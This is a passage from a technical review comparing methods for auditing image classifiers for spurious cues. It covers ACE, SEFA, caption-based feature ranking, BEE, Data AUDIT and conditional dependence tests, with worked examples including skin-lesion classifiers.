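ACE mostly found colours. It picked up the orange and red of the ambulance stripes but did not identify them as stripes, and it missed hair length. Soilis suggests that this was partly due to the pedestrian classifier. Many of the weights he looked at in this network were zero, perhaps because a two-class task needs only a fraction of the network. The activations might then contain too little information for ACE to group patches by shape. He did not test this explanation, and it can't account for the vehicle results, where the network was the original Inception-V3 and the groups were still hard to name.

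ACE did better than SEFA on the fish backgrounds. It ranked white dishes, water and fingers among the top five groups for their classes, while SEFA's top five for each class contained only colours and parts of the animals. The lobster's white plate ranked 32nd in the SECA list for the same classifier, so an auditor who read only the top of each list would have found it with ACE but not with SEFA. However, all the shark groups had a p-value of 0.066, above the 0.05 cutoff that Soilis used elsewhere.

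After fine-tuning, the result reversed. For the fish classifier, Balayn and colleagues list only two ACE groups that they could recognise, "white or light grey" and "white or beige". These might have come from plates, or from faces and hands, but an auditor could not tell which. SECA listed blue water, green grass, trees, faces and plates by name. For the pedestrians seen from the front or behind, ACE gave "dark grey hair or shirt" for women and "light brown skin" for men, which at least hints at the bias.

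The two methods also measure different things. V is high when a feature separates the labels, whereas a TCAV score is high when the feature pushes the classifier toward one label, even if it is just as common in pictures with the other label. "Black" had a TCAV score of 1.0 for ambulances, but annotators recorded it in 83% of the ambulances and 75% of the vans, so V was only 0.09. "Grey" had a TCAV score of 1.0 for men and a V of 0.08. Balayn and colleagues give its frequency as 59% for women and 68% for men. Soilis gives 80% for men, which must be an error because V would then be about 0.23.

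These features are not necessarily errors in ACE's results. TCAV changes the network's internal activations and measures the effect on the output, which is closer to a test of reliance than comparing frequencies is. But the score measures only the share of pictures whose output moves in the right direction, so a score of 1.0 can come from a very small effect on every picture.

SEFA's main advantage is that an auditor can test combinations of features and the absence of a feature. The side of a vehicle appears in both classes, but it was associated with "ambulance" when combined with a stripe (0.40) and with "moving van" when combined with the underside (0.27). ACE could find such a combination only if both parts were next to each other in one patch, and it cannot represent a missing stripe. It also discards patches too rare to form a group, so it might never score a hospital tag that appears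 in only a few X-rays.

The tests require more human labour than ACE. Annotating 300 pictures took the researchers three to five hours, depending on the task, whereas ACE needs people only to interpret its output.

The comparison favours SEFA because the researchers who developed it also decided what ACE's groups showed, and a different person might have recognised more in them. Soilis also used the smallest settings that Ghorbani and colleagues recommend. Neither the thesis nor the SECA paper reports ACE results for the date-stamp experiments, where the right answer was clearest.

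### What the experiments leave untested

The only evidence that the classifiers had learned the planted cues was their high accuracy. Soilis used accuracy on test pictures. Balayn and colleagues describe using accuracy on the training pictures, which is weaker evidence because a network can also memorise those. For the stamps, accuracy rose from 76% to about 99%, which leaves little doubt that the classifiers used them. But this doesn't show which part of a stamp they used, so it is unclear whether "yellow" or "white" was the right answer in the colour collection. Testing the classifiers on the same pictures with the stamps removed or swapped would have shown more reliably what they had learned.

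The experiments also had no negative control, meaning a classifier that is shown the stamps but does not use them. They therefore show that the method can find a cue that a classifier uses, but not how often it would report one that the classifier does not use. Adebayo and colleagues included such controls in their study of saliency maps, and the maps often marked a tag that the classifier did not use.

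All the planted cues were also easy to find for other reasons. Every picture had a stamp, the stamps were legible text, and the annotators knew they were there. A cue that occurs in 4% of the pictures, or one that is hard to put into words, would more realistically test whether the method can uncover something hidden.

The tasks had only two or three classes, and both networks date from the mid-2010s. They are convolutional networks, which build up their output from small neighbouring regions of the image. Many later classifiers are transformers, which can combine distant regions from the first layer onward. Neither study tested whether an annotator could find the stamp using a transformer's saliency maps.

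## Features named by models instead of annotators

In 2021, Balayn and colleagues relied on human annotators because DeepLabv3, the segmentation model they tried, outlined each pedestrian as a single region. A table built from its output would therefore have had no column for hair.

Researchers have since replaced the annotators with models that connect images to free text. Some write a caption for each image, and others search it for objects on a list. These models work much faster than people, but they do not use the saliency maps that directed SEFA's annotators to particular areas, so researchers need another way to connect the named features to the classifier.

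### Captions as columns

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, find and rank features in four steps:

1. A captioning model, ViT-GPT2, writes a description of each training picture, such as "a bird perched on top of a tree branch". The limit is 16 tokens, which are words or parts of words.
2. A language-processing program extracts the nouns and adjectives, here "bird", "top" and "tree branch".
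3. The researchers drop words that occur fewer than ten times, since these may be errors.
4. They score every combination of a class and a remaining word by how much the classifier's accuracy differs between pictures with and without the word.

Models named 345 features in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Processing its roughly 183,000 training and validation pictures took 4.6 hours on one graphics card, about as long as the Delft researchers needed to annotate 300 pictures.

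For the score, let M₁ be the classifier's accuracy on pictures of a class that have the feature, and M₀ its accuracy on pictures of the same class that lack it. Then

γ = tanh | log(M₁ / M₀) |.

The score is 0 when the two accuracies are equal and approaches 1 when one is much lower than the other. With a natural logarithm, it simplifies to

γ = |M₁² − M₀²| / (M₁² + M₀²),

so accuracies of 90% and 60% give a score of 0.38. Zheng and colleagues set the score to 0 if every picture of the class has the feature or none does.

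Unlike Cramér's V in SEFA, this score compares only pictures with the same true label. In the collection of 1,000 stamped pictures with exceptions, the person recogniser classifies every woman correctly whatever the colour of her stamp, so "white" scores 0. The colour reader correctly classifies every woman with a white stamp and misclassifies every woman with a yellow one, so "white" scores 1.

Zheng and colleagues tested the score on Waterbirds, a benchmark that combines cut-out birds with land or water backgrounds. In the training set, most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. The top ten features for landbirds included "pool", "boat", "pond" and "beach", while those for waterbirds included "forest", "tree" and "branch". The lists look reversed because the score ignores whether accuracy is higher with or without the feature. "Pool" scores highly for landbirds because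 it pushes the classifier toward "waterbird". An auditor who assumed that the listed features lead the classifier to predict "landbird" would have it backwards, so the table should also record the direction of the difference.

The score also ignores how many pictures it is based on. A word must occur at least ten times in the whole dataset, but it may describe only two or three pictures of a particular class, so a single mistake can change the accuracy greatly. This may explain why the top ten features for blond hair in CelebA include "apple", "flag" and "blow dryer" but not "man" or "male", even though the known bias is gender. Only 1,387 of the 24,267 training pictures of blond people show men. An auditor could reduce this problem by requiring a minimum number of pictures in each group and testing whether the difference in accuracy is significant.

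The researchers developed the score to retrain classifiers, not to produce a list for an auditor. They grouped pictures with similar scores and trained the classifier on a balanced selection from the groups. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 66.4% to 87.3%, compared with 81.7% when they used the plain difference M₁ − M₀ instead. This is evidence that the score contains useful information about the classifier's weaknesses, but retraining can succeed even if many features are misnamed.

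### The accuracy gap and the yellow taxi

Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, use an object detector instead of captions. The detector, OWL-ViT, can search for any object that a user names in text. They gave it a long list of object names from Visual Genome, an annotated image collection, and left out the names of the classes themselves. They then ranked the features by the accuracy gap:

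δ = M₁ − M₀.

They applied this to CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP converts both pictures and text into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar when a picture and a text match. It can therefore classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a can opener". For one version of CLIP, the gaps on ImageNet included:

| Class | Feature | Gap in percentage points | Label often given by mistake |
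|---|---|---|---|
| baby pacifier | baby | 62.1 | water bottle |
| can opener | can | 45.2 | letter opener |
| eraser | hand | 18.5 | pencil case |
| whistle | ring | 15.2 | padlock |

Yang and colleagues elsewhere report the pacifier gap as 69.1 points. On ImageNet's validation pictures, CLIP recognised 30.8% of the pacifiers shown without a baby. There are only 50 validation pictures per class, so this could be as few as four correct out of 13. For this reason, they searched for features in the larger training set.

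The gap and the score γ use the same two accuracies but can rank features differently. The next table uses Yang and colleagues' results for two versions of CLIP on Waterbirds. The last column applies Zheng and colleagues' formula to those results.

| Version of CLIP | Class | Accuracy on water | Accuracy on land | δ for water | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | waterbird | 91.6% | 59.0% | 33 points | 0.41 |
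| ResNet-50 | landbird | 44.9% | 93.4% | −49 points | 0.62 |
| ViT-L/14 | waterbird | 55.6% | 34.0% | 22 points | 0.46 |
| ViT-L/14 | landbird | 90.2% | 99.3% | −9 points | 0.10 |

For waterbirds, the gap is larger with ResNet-50, but γ is larger with ViT-L/14 because its drop from 55.6% to 34.0% is greater in relative terms. The sign of δ shows that water helps the classifier recognise waterbirds and makes it worse at recognising landbirds.

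Neither measure shows whether a feature is spurious. Yang and colleagues give the example of yellow taxis. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of yellow taxis and 60% of the others. Yellow paint is real evidence that a car is a taxi, and a person would also find a grey taxi harder to recognise. But the same 35-point gap could appear between boats with and without water behind them, where the water is a spurious feature. The gap shows only that the classifier does worse without the feature. Yang and colleagues therefore have someone who knows the subject judge the top features, which is much less work than labelling every picture.

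A gap can also appear when the classifier does not use the feature. For example, if photographers tend to show pacifiers from further away when there is no baby, those pictures may be harder to classify because the pacifier is smaller, even for a classifier that ignores babies.

### Reading cues from the classifier's weights

Both scores need counterexamples, which are pictures of a class without its usual cue. In the original stamp collection, no woman has a yellow stamp, so the accuracy gap for white stamps is undefined and γ is 0 by definition. Păduraru and colleagues designed BEE, first posted as WASP, for such cases. It examines the classifier's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of its mistakes.

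BEE trains a simple classifier on top of CLIP. This classifier has one list of weights per class, and it gives a picture the label whose weights are most similar to the picture's embedding. Text embeddings have the same format, so BEE can also compare the weights with a phrase such as "firemen". It works as follows:

1. It sets the initial weights for each class to the embedding of the class name, such as "fire truck".
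2. It trains the weights on the labelled pictures and leaves CLIP itself unchanged. If firemen often appear beside fire trucks, the weights for "fire truck" can drift toward "firemen".
3. A captioning model describes the pictures, and a keyword extractor selects phrases from the captions.
4. A language model and WordNet, a database of word meanings, remove phrases related to the classes themselves.
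5. BEE scores the remaining phrases for each class and keeps those at the top.

If w_k is the list of trained weights for class k and e_c is the embedding of phrase c, the score is

s(k, c) = w_k · e_c − min_j (w_j · e_c),

where the dot product measures similarity and the minimum is over all the classes. To decide how many phrases to keep, BEE sorts the scores, smooths the resulting curve and draws a straight line between its ends. It cuts the list where the curve is furthest below the line.

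With two classes, a positive score is the difference between the phrase's similarity to one class and its similarity to the other. With 1,000 classes, BEE subtracts only the lowest similarity, so a phrase like "water" can score highly for many classes. The formula also uses the final weights rather than their change from the starting values. CLIP probably places "firemen" close to "fire truck" already, so the phrase could score highly even if training had little effect.

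Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that they can't formally separate what the classifier learned from the dataset from what was already in CLIP. They argue that the dataset is the main source, because the cues also mislead ImageNet classifiers trained without CLIP. They gave several of these classifiers the generated pictures of peafowl with firemen that had misled the CLIP-based one:

| Classifier | Accuracy on peafowl alone | Accuracy on peafowl with firemen |
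|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 100% | 5.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 30.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 100% | 55.9% |
| Swin-B | 100% | 81.5% |

Every classifier did worse on pictures with firemen, but by very different amounts. An auditor can therefore use BEE's list for hypotheses about another classifier, but has to test that classifier separately. The list is useful in this way because BEE can't read most classifiers' weights directly. The weights of Soilis's Inception-V3, for example, are not in the same format as text embeddings.

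The results for shrimp are harder to interpret. The CLIP-based classifier recognised a Bernese mountain dog in 99.8% of pictures of the dog alone, but in only 10.6% when the prompt added shrimp and pasta. BEE had linked shrimp to "American lobster", and the classifier gave that label to 37.2% of these pictures. It gave other labels to more than half of them, possibly because of the pasta, so the drop in accuracy overstates the effect of the link between shrimp and lobster.

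A better test of the ranking comes from an experiment without counterexamples. Păduraru and colleagues removed every landbird on water and every waterbird on land from the training data. They then trained a classifier with a penalty if the weights for one class were closer to a listed phrase than those for the other class. The accuracy in the worst group depended on which phrases they used:

| Phrases in the penalty | Waterbirds | CelebA |
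|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 9.6% |
| Random phrases unrelated to the classes | 46.6% | 9.4% |
| Phrases from Lg, a method based on captions | 50.4% | 8.3% |
| Phrases from BEE | 57.9% | 10.4% |

On Waterbirds, BEE's phrases helped much more than random ones, so its ranking must contain information about the background cue. On CelebA, they made almost no difference.

Păduraru and colleagues also compared BEE with three other methods. B2T extracts keywords from captions of misclassified pictures, while Lg and SpLiCE look for concepts that are more typical of one class than of the others. The researchers added the phrases from each method to CLIP's text prompts, as in "a photo of a waterbird in the forest", and measured accuracy in the worst group. On Waterbirds, it was 35.2% with plain prompts, between 46.1% and 48.1% with the other methods, and 50.3% with BEE. BEE's lead over the other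 methods is small, and the test measures whether a phrase helps CLIP classify pictures, which it could do without being a cue that a particular trained classifier uses.

### Screening the variables in a dataset

Some datasets come with named features already. Medical images, for example, often have records of the hospital, the camera or the patient's age. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, developed a way to screen these variables before anyone trains a classifier to make the diagnosis. It measures two properties of each variable A:

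- *Utility* is the mutual information between A and the true label Y, written I(A; Y). It measures how much knowing the variable would help someone guess the diagnosis.
- *Detectability* measures how well the images reveal the variable. A neural network learns to predict A from the images, and its predictions are called Â. Detectability is I(A; Â | Y), the mutual information between the real and predicted values among images with the same label.

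The researchers rescale both values so that variables with different numbers of categories can be compared. A variable is a potential shortcut if both values are high and it has no medical connection to the diagnosis.

To show why detectability must be measured among images with the same label, they invented a variable that left no trace in the images. They assigned its values at random but made "yes" more common for malignant skin lesions. The network still predicted the variable much better than chance, because it could recognise signs of malignancy and guess "yes" when it found them. Among images with the same diagnosis, its predictions contained no detectable information about the variable.

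Pavlak and colleagues also planted visible artifacts, such as image compression, in skin lesion photographs from the HAM10000 dataset. Their method detected the artifact in 32 of the 36 combinations they tested of an artifact and a strength of association with malignancy. The four misses all involved very light compression, which had almost no effect on classifiers trained with it. For the other artifacts, the researchers reversed the association in the test images and measured how much worse the classifiers did. Performance tended to drop more when utility was higher and, among artifacts with equal utility, when detectability was higher. This is good evidence that the two measures predict which variables could mislead a classifier.

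Among the real variables in HAM10000, image source was the greatest concern. The photographs came from two sites, and the network could tell which site each came from. Skin tone was the next greatest concern, followed by rulers and ink marks on the skin.

Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, extended the method to text and tables under the name G-AUDIT. They also applied it to ISIC 2019, a larger skin-lesion collection with 25,331 training images:

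| Variable | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions, but the network could still recover the original height and width. These variables are probably proxies for the camera or clinic, which leaves other traces in a photograph. Skin colour was moderately detectable but had no utility in this collection, meaning a classifier would gain nothing by using it to predict malignancy.

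Even a utility of 0.05 can matter. If a yes-or-no variable and malignancy each occur in half the images, a utility of 0.05 means that they match in about 63% of the images, which corresponds to a Cramér's V of about 0.26. To estimate the possible harm, Drenkow and colleagues planted an easily visible artifact with the same utility as the real variables and reversed its association with malignancy in the test images. The classifier's AUC fell by about 0.2. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one, and guessing gives 0.5.

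That figure is close to a worst case, and it doesn't show what a diagnostic classifier trained on the original images has learned. Utility depends only on the variable and the true labels, and detectability comes from a separate network that the researchers trained to find the variable. The colour reader and the person recogniser would therefore get the same audit result for the stamp, because the method doesn't use either program. For this reason, Drenkow and colleagues present their results as hypotheses. They also note that an expert has to exclude useful medical signs, which can have high utility and detectability too.

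The method is also limited to recorded variables. It could flag the hospital for an auditor, but it would miss a metal token if the records didn't include tokens or anything closely related to them.

### More images, different mistakes

Automatic naming removes most of the limits on sample size. With CelebA's 162,770 training pictures, a feature with a V of only 0.005 would pass the 0.05 cutoff in a chi-square test, so the p-value would rule out few features. Larger samples help most with rare cues. A tag that appears in one picture in a thousand would probably be absent from a sample of 300, but about 160 of the CelebA pictures would contain it.

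This helps only if the model mentions the tag. Zheng and colleagues obtained about four features per picture, because their captions were short and covered mainly the most prominent things. Such captions could easily omit a small stamp in the corner. The team also stored nouns and adjectives separately, so their table would miss a cue like Soilis's "yellow-hour". Yang and colleagues used an object detector, which can't name a blurred background.

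The names can also be wrong. Zheng and colleagues report that their captioning model could mistake a lemon on a tree for a yellow bird. In CelebA, the feature "christmas tree" selected portraits with reddish backgrounds, and "phone" selected people with a hand near their face. The pictures grouped under each name still had something in common, which was enough for retraining, but an auditor who read only the names would look for phones instead of hands near faces. The landbird list for Waterbirds also includes "surfboard" and "frisbee", which are unlikely to appear in pictures made from cut-out birds and landscapes. The model may have guessed them from beach backgrounds.

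Errors like these are worse than random omissions, which only lower V. If a model outputs "surfboard" for every picture of a beach, the "surfboard" column can have a high V, and adding more pictures will not correct it. The auditor has to look at some of the pictures behind every highly ranked feature. ViT-GPT2 dates from 2022, and newer captioning models would probably make fewer mistakes and give more detail, but any model trained on photographs may have learned spurious correlations.

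Using CLIP to fill in the columns does not avoid this problem. In a study with 20 participants, *Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis* (2026) compared CLIP's similarity scores with the concepts that people used to organise a collection of images. For most concepts, CLIP did not reliably score the images that belonged to the concept higher than those that did not. The study also found that about 60% of the concepts were named by only one participant. A single human annotator is therefore likely to overlook features that someone else would name.

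The missing saliency maps affect the table's meaning more. *Zero Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision Critical Features* (2026) points out that such captioning models are designed for general visual understanding, not to explain a classifier's decisions. Two classifiers would get identical feature columns for the same pictures. If an auditor ran SEFA's chi-square test on these columns, "water" would be associated with "shark" for any accurate classifier, whether or not it used the water.

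Leaving out the maps also removes some errors. A model that read every stamp would not produce the false association for "year" in Soilis's colour collection. An auditor could restore the filter by cropping each picture to its salient areas before captioning it, but this would also bring back the maps' omissions and false alarms. With captions of whole pictures, the auditor has to get evidence about the classifier by comparing pictures with the same true label or by testing the classifier itself.

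## Separating the use of a cue from its correlation with the class

An accurate classifier's predictions are associated with anything associated with a class, as the person recogniser's predictions were with white stamps. An auditor can remove the association that comes from the class by comparing only images with the same true label. If the cue and the prediction are still associated among those images, the class does not explain the association.

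### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

Suppose a dataset has 500 images each of classes A and B, and a cue appears in 80% of the A images and 20% of the B images. Two classifiers are each right on 90% of the images. The cue-blind classifier errs on 10% of images whether or not they contain the cue. The cue-using classifier is right on 95% of images where the cue fits the class, meaning A images with the cue and B images without it, but on only 70% of the others. They label the following numbers of images "A":

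| True label and cue | Images | Cue-blind classifier | Cue-using classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with cue | 400 | 360 | 380 |
| A, without cue | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| B, with cue | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| B, without cue | 400 | 40 | 20 |

If the auditor ignores the true labels, both classifiers appear to use the cue. The cue-blind classifier assigns the label "A" to 370 of the 500 images with the cue and 130 of the 500 without it, which gives a Cramér's V of 0.48. The cue-using classifier assigns "A" to 410 of the images with the cue and 90 of those without it, which gives a V of 0.64.

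Within class A, the cue-blind classifier gives the label "A" to 90% of images with the cue and 90% of those without it, so V is 0. For the cue-using classifier, the shares are 95% and 70%, and V is 0.33. The results for class B are the same.

No cutoff for the overall V could replace this comparison. A perfect classifier that ignored the cue would have a V of 0.60, because that is the association between the cue and the true label, and the classifier that uses the cue has a V of only 0.64.

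With two classes, an auditor can also calculate the association within classes from three overall ones. Let X be the cue, P the predicted label and Y the true label, and let each r be a Cramér's V with a sign for its direction. The *partial correlation* is

r(X, P | Y) = [ r(X, P) − r(X, Y) × r(P, Y) ] / √( [1 − r(X, Y)²] × [1 − r(P, Y)²] ).

Here r(X, Y) is 0.6 and r(P, Y) is 0.8 for both classifiers. Their product, 0.48, accounts for the whole association of the cue-blind classifier. For the cue-using classifier it leaves 0.16, and dividing by 0.48 gives a partial correlation of 0.33. The partial correlation pools the two classes, so opposite effects in A and B could cancel. To avoid this, the auditor can compute chi-square separately in each class and add the results. With 300 images, the total for the cue-using classifier would be about 33, far above the 0.05 cutoff of 5.99 for two classes.

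The formula also implies that if a classifier ignores a feature, the feature's V with the predicted label cannot exceed the V between the predicted and true labels. Soilis's pedestrian classifier was right 76.25% of the time, which makes this maximum about 0.53 if both labels are equally common. He reported a V of 0.61 for "short" hair in one sample, which suggests that the class alone did not produce the association, but 0.44 in another, which is compatible with a classifier that ignores hair length.

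### From a causal graph to a test

Reimers, Runge and Denzler (2020), in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, gave this comparison a causal justification. They represent supervised learning as a graph, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the first helps determine the second. The true label has arrows to the training set and to the features of each new image. The training set has an arrow to the network's weights, and the weights and some of the image's features have arrows to the prediction. The auditor wants to know whether the feature X has an arrow to the prediction.

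To find out, they use a principle from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. If two variables are statistically dependent, then one causes the other or a third variable causes both. The prediction can't cause the feature, because the image exists before the classifier processes it. The only common cause in the graph is the true label, and comparing images with the same true label removes its influence. If the feature and the prediction are still dependent, the feature must influence the prediction:

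X ⊥̸ P | Y.

The symbols mean that X and P are not independent given Y. The auditor needs only the columns X, P and Y, so the test works even when the classifier's weights and gradients are secret.

SEFA's feature columns do not quite meet the conditions, because they depend on the classifier's saliency maps. If the maps differ between the two predicted labels, that difference alone could produce an association within a class. For this test, an auditor should instead record whether the cue is visible anywhere in the image.

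Reimers and colleagues checked the method on a network trained on 10,000 noisy images, each showing a box or a cross. Seven small pixel patterns appear in every box and in no cross, so any one of them is enough to tell the classes apart. The network had a single filter the size of one pattern, and they could inspect this filter to see which pattern it had learned.

The network classified every test image correctly, and all seven patterns were almost perfectly correlated with its output. The squared correlation was 1.000 for the pattern it used, which was the one in its filter, and between 0.978 and 0.985 for the other six. Among images with the same true label, only the pattern it used was significantly associated with the output. The p-values for the other six ranged from 0.38 to 0.98.

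The test could separate the patterns because the researchers used the network's numerical score rather than its predicted label. Noise makes each pattern slightly stronger or weaker from image to image, and the score rises and falls with the pattern in the filter. The predicted labels would have been useless because a classifier that never errs gives every image in a class the same label, which leaves no variation for a feature to explain.

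A numerical score does not help if the cue never varies within a class. In Soilis's colour collection, every man has a yellow date, so we cannot measure the effect of yellow by comparing men with men. A few exceptions may not be enough either. If a cue appears in 99% of one class and 1% of the other, a sample of 300 images will contain only about three that break the pattern.

Small samples also make negative results hard to interpret. Reimers and colleagues tested whether a classifier for two species of sparrow used the yellow patches near the eyes or the white throat markings, which distinguish the species. They found no significant effect for the size or colour of either marking, but they had only 120 images. Even a simple correlation test with that many images would miss a true partial correlation of 0.2 about four times in ten.

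They had more data for MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 object classes. In one classifier, the score depended on the object's area for 73 classes, on its vertical position for 51 and on its horizontal position for 10. Training included random left-to-right flips, which probably explains why horizontal position mattered less. An advantage of the test is that it can detect the use of position and size, which a saliency map can't mark as features. Area had no detectable effect for toasters and hairdryers, and the researchers suggest that the network might recognise these from context. But each appears in fewer than 75 images, so the test may have missed an effect.

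### Why an accurate classifier is not independent of the cue

Some training methods try to remove a bias by making the network's output independent of the cue. Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, prove that this is the wrong goal for a common kind of bias. Suppose a collection contains mostly pale dogs and dark cats. The animal's shape is the signal S, which determines the true label Y, and the colour of its fur is the cue B. The proof treats all the relationships as linear:

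Y = ζS and B = α₁S + α₂B*,

where B* is the part of the cue that is independent of the signal. The image contains both S and B, and the proof assumes that a classifier can recover S from it. The cue is related to the label in the training data but not where people will use the classifier.

The optimal classifier recovers the signal and outputs the correct label, so its prediction P equals ζS. Its covariance with the cue is

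cov(P, B) = ζα₁ var(S).

This is zero only if the signal never varies, the label doesn't depend on it, or the dataset is unbiased. In a biased dataset, the optimal classifier's output is therefore not independent of the cue, even though the classifier ignores fur colour. But the output is independent of the cue given the true label, because it equals the true label and can't vary among images that share it.

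When a cue correlates with the class, a method that penalises any association between the classifier's output and the cue will also penalise the optimal classifier. Reimers and colleagues cite an age classifier whose score on unbiased test images fell from 0.789 to 0.781 after such a method reduced its gender bias. They recommend penalising only the association that remains among images with the same label.

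The theorem does not hold in reverse, so a classifier can pass the conditional test and still use the cue. In the original stamp collection, the program that reads only colours also outputs the true label for every image. Its output is therefore independent of the stamp given the label, even though it uses only the stamp.

The assumptions also exclude cases where the cue has a real effect on the outcome, so an accurate classifier may need it. Reimers and colleagues give the example of predicting absence from work, where pregnancy links a person's sex to the outcome. Another excluded case is an image from which the signal can't be recovered. If a photograph is too blurred to show the animal's shape, the best guess under the biased training data would use the colour of its fur.

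### Which features skin-lesion classifiers use

Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, applied the test to classifiers for skin cancer. They trained two kinds of model from earlier competitions:

- Perez and colleagues' design makes a yes-or-no decision about either melanoma or seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. It combines the predictions for several altered copies of each image. The researchers tested nine melanoma versions and six keratosis versions.
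- Gessert and colleagues' design won a 2019 competition with a large group of networks. The researchers trained a smaller version with five networks, which gives a score for each of eight kinds of lesion.

This gave 23 sets of scores to test, but they do not come from 23 independent classifiers. The eight scores in the second group come from the same networks, and the nine melanoma versions use only three network designs.

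Dermatologists distinguish melanomas from moles with the ABCD rule, which stands for asymmetry, border, colour and dermoscopic structures (patterns visible through a skin microscope). The researchers automated the first three and took the structures from existing annotations:

- *Asymmetry* is scored by the number of perpendicular lines, from zero to two, along which the lesion is nearly symmetric. A line counts if the lesion and its mirror image overlap by more than 90%.
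- *Border* is 4πA/P², where A is the lesion's area and P its perimeter. The value is 1 for a circle and lower for a ragged outline.
- *Colour* is the number of colours present out of six.
- *Dermoscopic structures* is the number of structures present out of five.

For the colour score, they defined each colour as a range of hue, saturation and brightness. The supplement by Reimers and colleagues lists these ranges:

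| Colour | Brightness | Saturation | Hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | at most 15% | any | any |
| Dark brown | 40% to 60% | at least 60% | 11° to 47° |
| Light brown | 70% to 90% | at least 50% | 0° to 40° |
| Red | at least 80% | at least 70% | 350° through 0° to 25° |
| Blue-grey | at least 60% | at least 30% | 216° to 252° |
| White | at least 90% | at most 10% | any |

A colour counts as present if a single pixel of the lesion falls within its range, so one dark hair across the lesion could add "black" to the score. Some pixels count as both red and light brown, while a brown with 65% brightness counts as neither light nor dark. The score is therefore a rough substitute for a dermatologist's judgement, and a classifier might use colour in ways the score doesn't capture.

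They also tested four features that could indicate bias. Age and sex came from patient records. For skin colour, they took a ten-by-ten-pixel square from the top left corner of the image and reduced its colours to a single number. The fourth feature was the area covered by the large, bright coloured patches that appear beside the lesion in many images from SONIC, a study of moles in children. Every image with a patch shows a harmless mole, so a classifier could learn to treat the patch as evidence against melanoma.

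Finally, to check for false alarms, they added four features that should have little or no effect. These were the lesion's orientation, its symmetry about a random line, its image number in the archive, and the digit that a handwritten-digit classifier assigned to its outline.

The researchers ran three tests on each combination of a feature and a set of scores, with a significance level of 0.01:

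1. *Partial correlation* subtracts the class average from both the feature and the score, then measures the correlation between what remains. It detects only linear relationships.
2. *FCIT* checks whether a decision tree predicts one variable better when it has access to the other. It can detect curved relationships but has known failure cases.
3. *HSIC* also starts by subtracting class averages. It then uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two values are, to detect nonlinear relationships.

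They counted a feature as used if at least two tests were positive. Their printed test results give the following totals:

| Feature | Melanoma versions (of 9) | Keratosis versions (of 6) | Scores from the five-network model (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Border | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Colour | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Dermoscopic structures | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Age | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Sex | 3 | 0 | 1 |
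| Skin colour | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Coloured patches | 9 | 5 | 8 |

For dermoscopic structures, the paper's text gives one melanoma version and four keratosis versions, but its table does not match. The conference slides by Reimers and colleagues cover more versions of Perez's design and report patches for only five of the eight scores in the last column. The paper and the slides both show that nearly all versions of Perez's design depend on patches.

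The asymmetry result is the reverse of the one from 2020, when the researchers applied the test to the same kind of classifier and found that symmetry mattered for keratosis (p = 0.022) but not for melanoma. The 2020 validation set had only 150 images, compared with 10,015 in the later study, so the earlier test could easily have missed an effect for melanoma. Its keratosis result would not have passed the stricter cutoff of 0.01.

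### What an association within a class can mean

An association within a class shows that the prediction contains information about the feature, but the classifier may have obtained this information from something else. The researchers avoid this problem in their causal graph by assuming that all other features are independent of the one under test, but they acknowledge that features with names people understand are rarely independent. For example, a lesion's perimeter also contains information about its area, so they divided by the squared perimeter in the border score.

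Images with patches come from a study of children, so they may also differ from other images of moles in the camera, the lighting and the children's skin. A classifier that recognised any of these differences could give lower melanoma scores to images with patches even if it ignored the patches themselves. An auditor would have to edit the patches to tell whether the classifier uses them. The skin-colour score has a similar weakness, because the colour in the corner of a photograph also depends on the lighting.

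Broad classes can also make a classifier's scores correlate with a cue it doesn't use. "Not melanoma" includes moles, which are common in young people, and keratoses, which are more common in older people. Suppose a classifier ignores age but gives keratoses higher melanoma scores than moles because keratoses look more like melanomas. Among images with the true label "not melanoma", its scores would then rise with the patient's age. The auditor can reduce this problem by comparing images with the same detailed diagnosis.

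An auditor can also condition on other recorded features, for example by comparing only moles in children from the same hospital. But each added condition leaves fewer images in every group, and conditioning can't remove the influence of a feature nobody recorded.

### When the tests disagree

The three tests in the skin-lesion study often disagreed. For dermoscopic structures, HSIC was positive for 20 of the 23 sets of scores and partial correlation for only four. Reimers and colleagues suggest that many structures make a lesion harder to classify without favouring any one diagnosis. Such structures would change how much the scores vary without shifting their average, a change that HSIC can detect but partial correlation can't.

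However, HSIC also raised more false alarms. It was positive for 12 (13%) of the 92 combinations of a set of scores and a feature that should hardly matter, when we would expect about one at a significance level of 0.01. The majority vote reduced the false alarms to three, although the paper's text counts two. Two of the three involved the image number and may not be pure false alarms, because images from the same source have consecutive numbers.

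The researchers' data preparation may have contributed to this. They subtracted the class averages and then shuffled the values across the whole dataset to see what HSIC would be by chance. Subtracting the averages does not remove differences in spread between the classes. If the scores and a feature both vary more among melanomas than among moles, large deviations in both will tend to occur in the same images. HSIC can detect this as a dependence even if the classifier ignores the feature.

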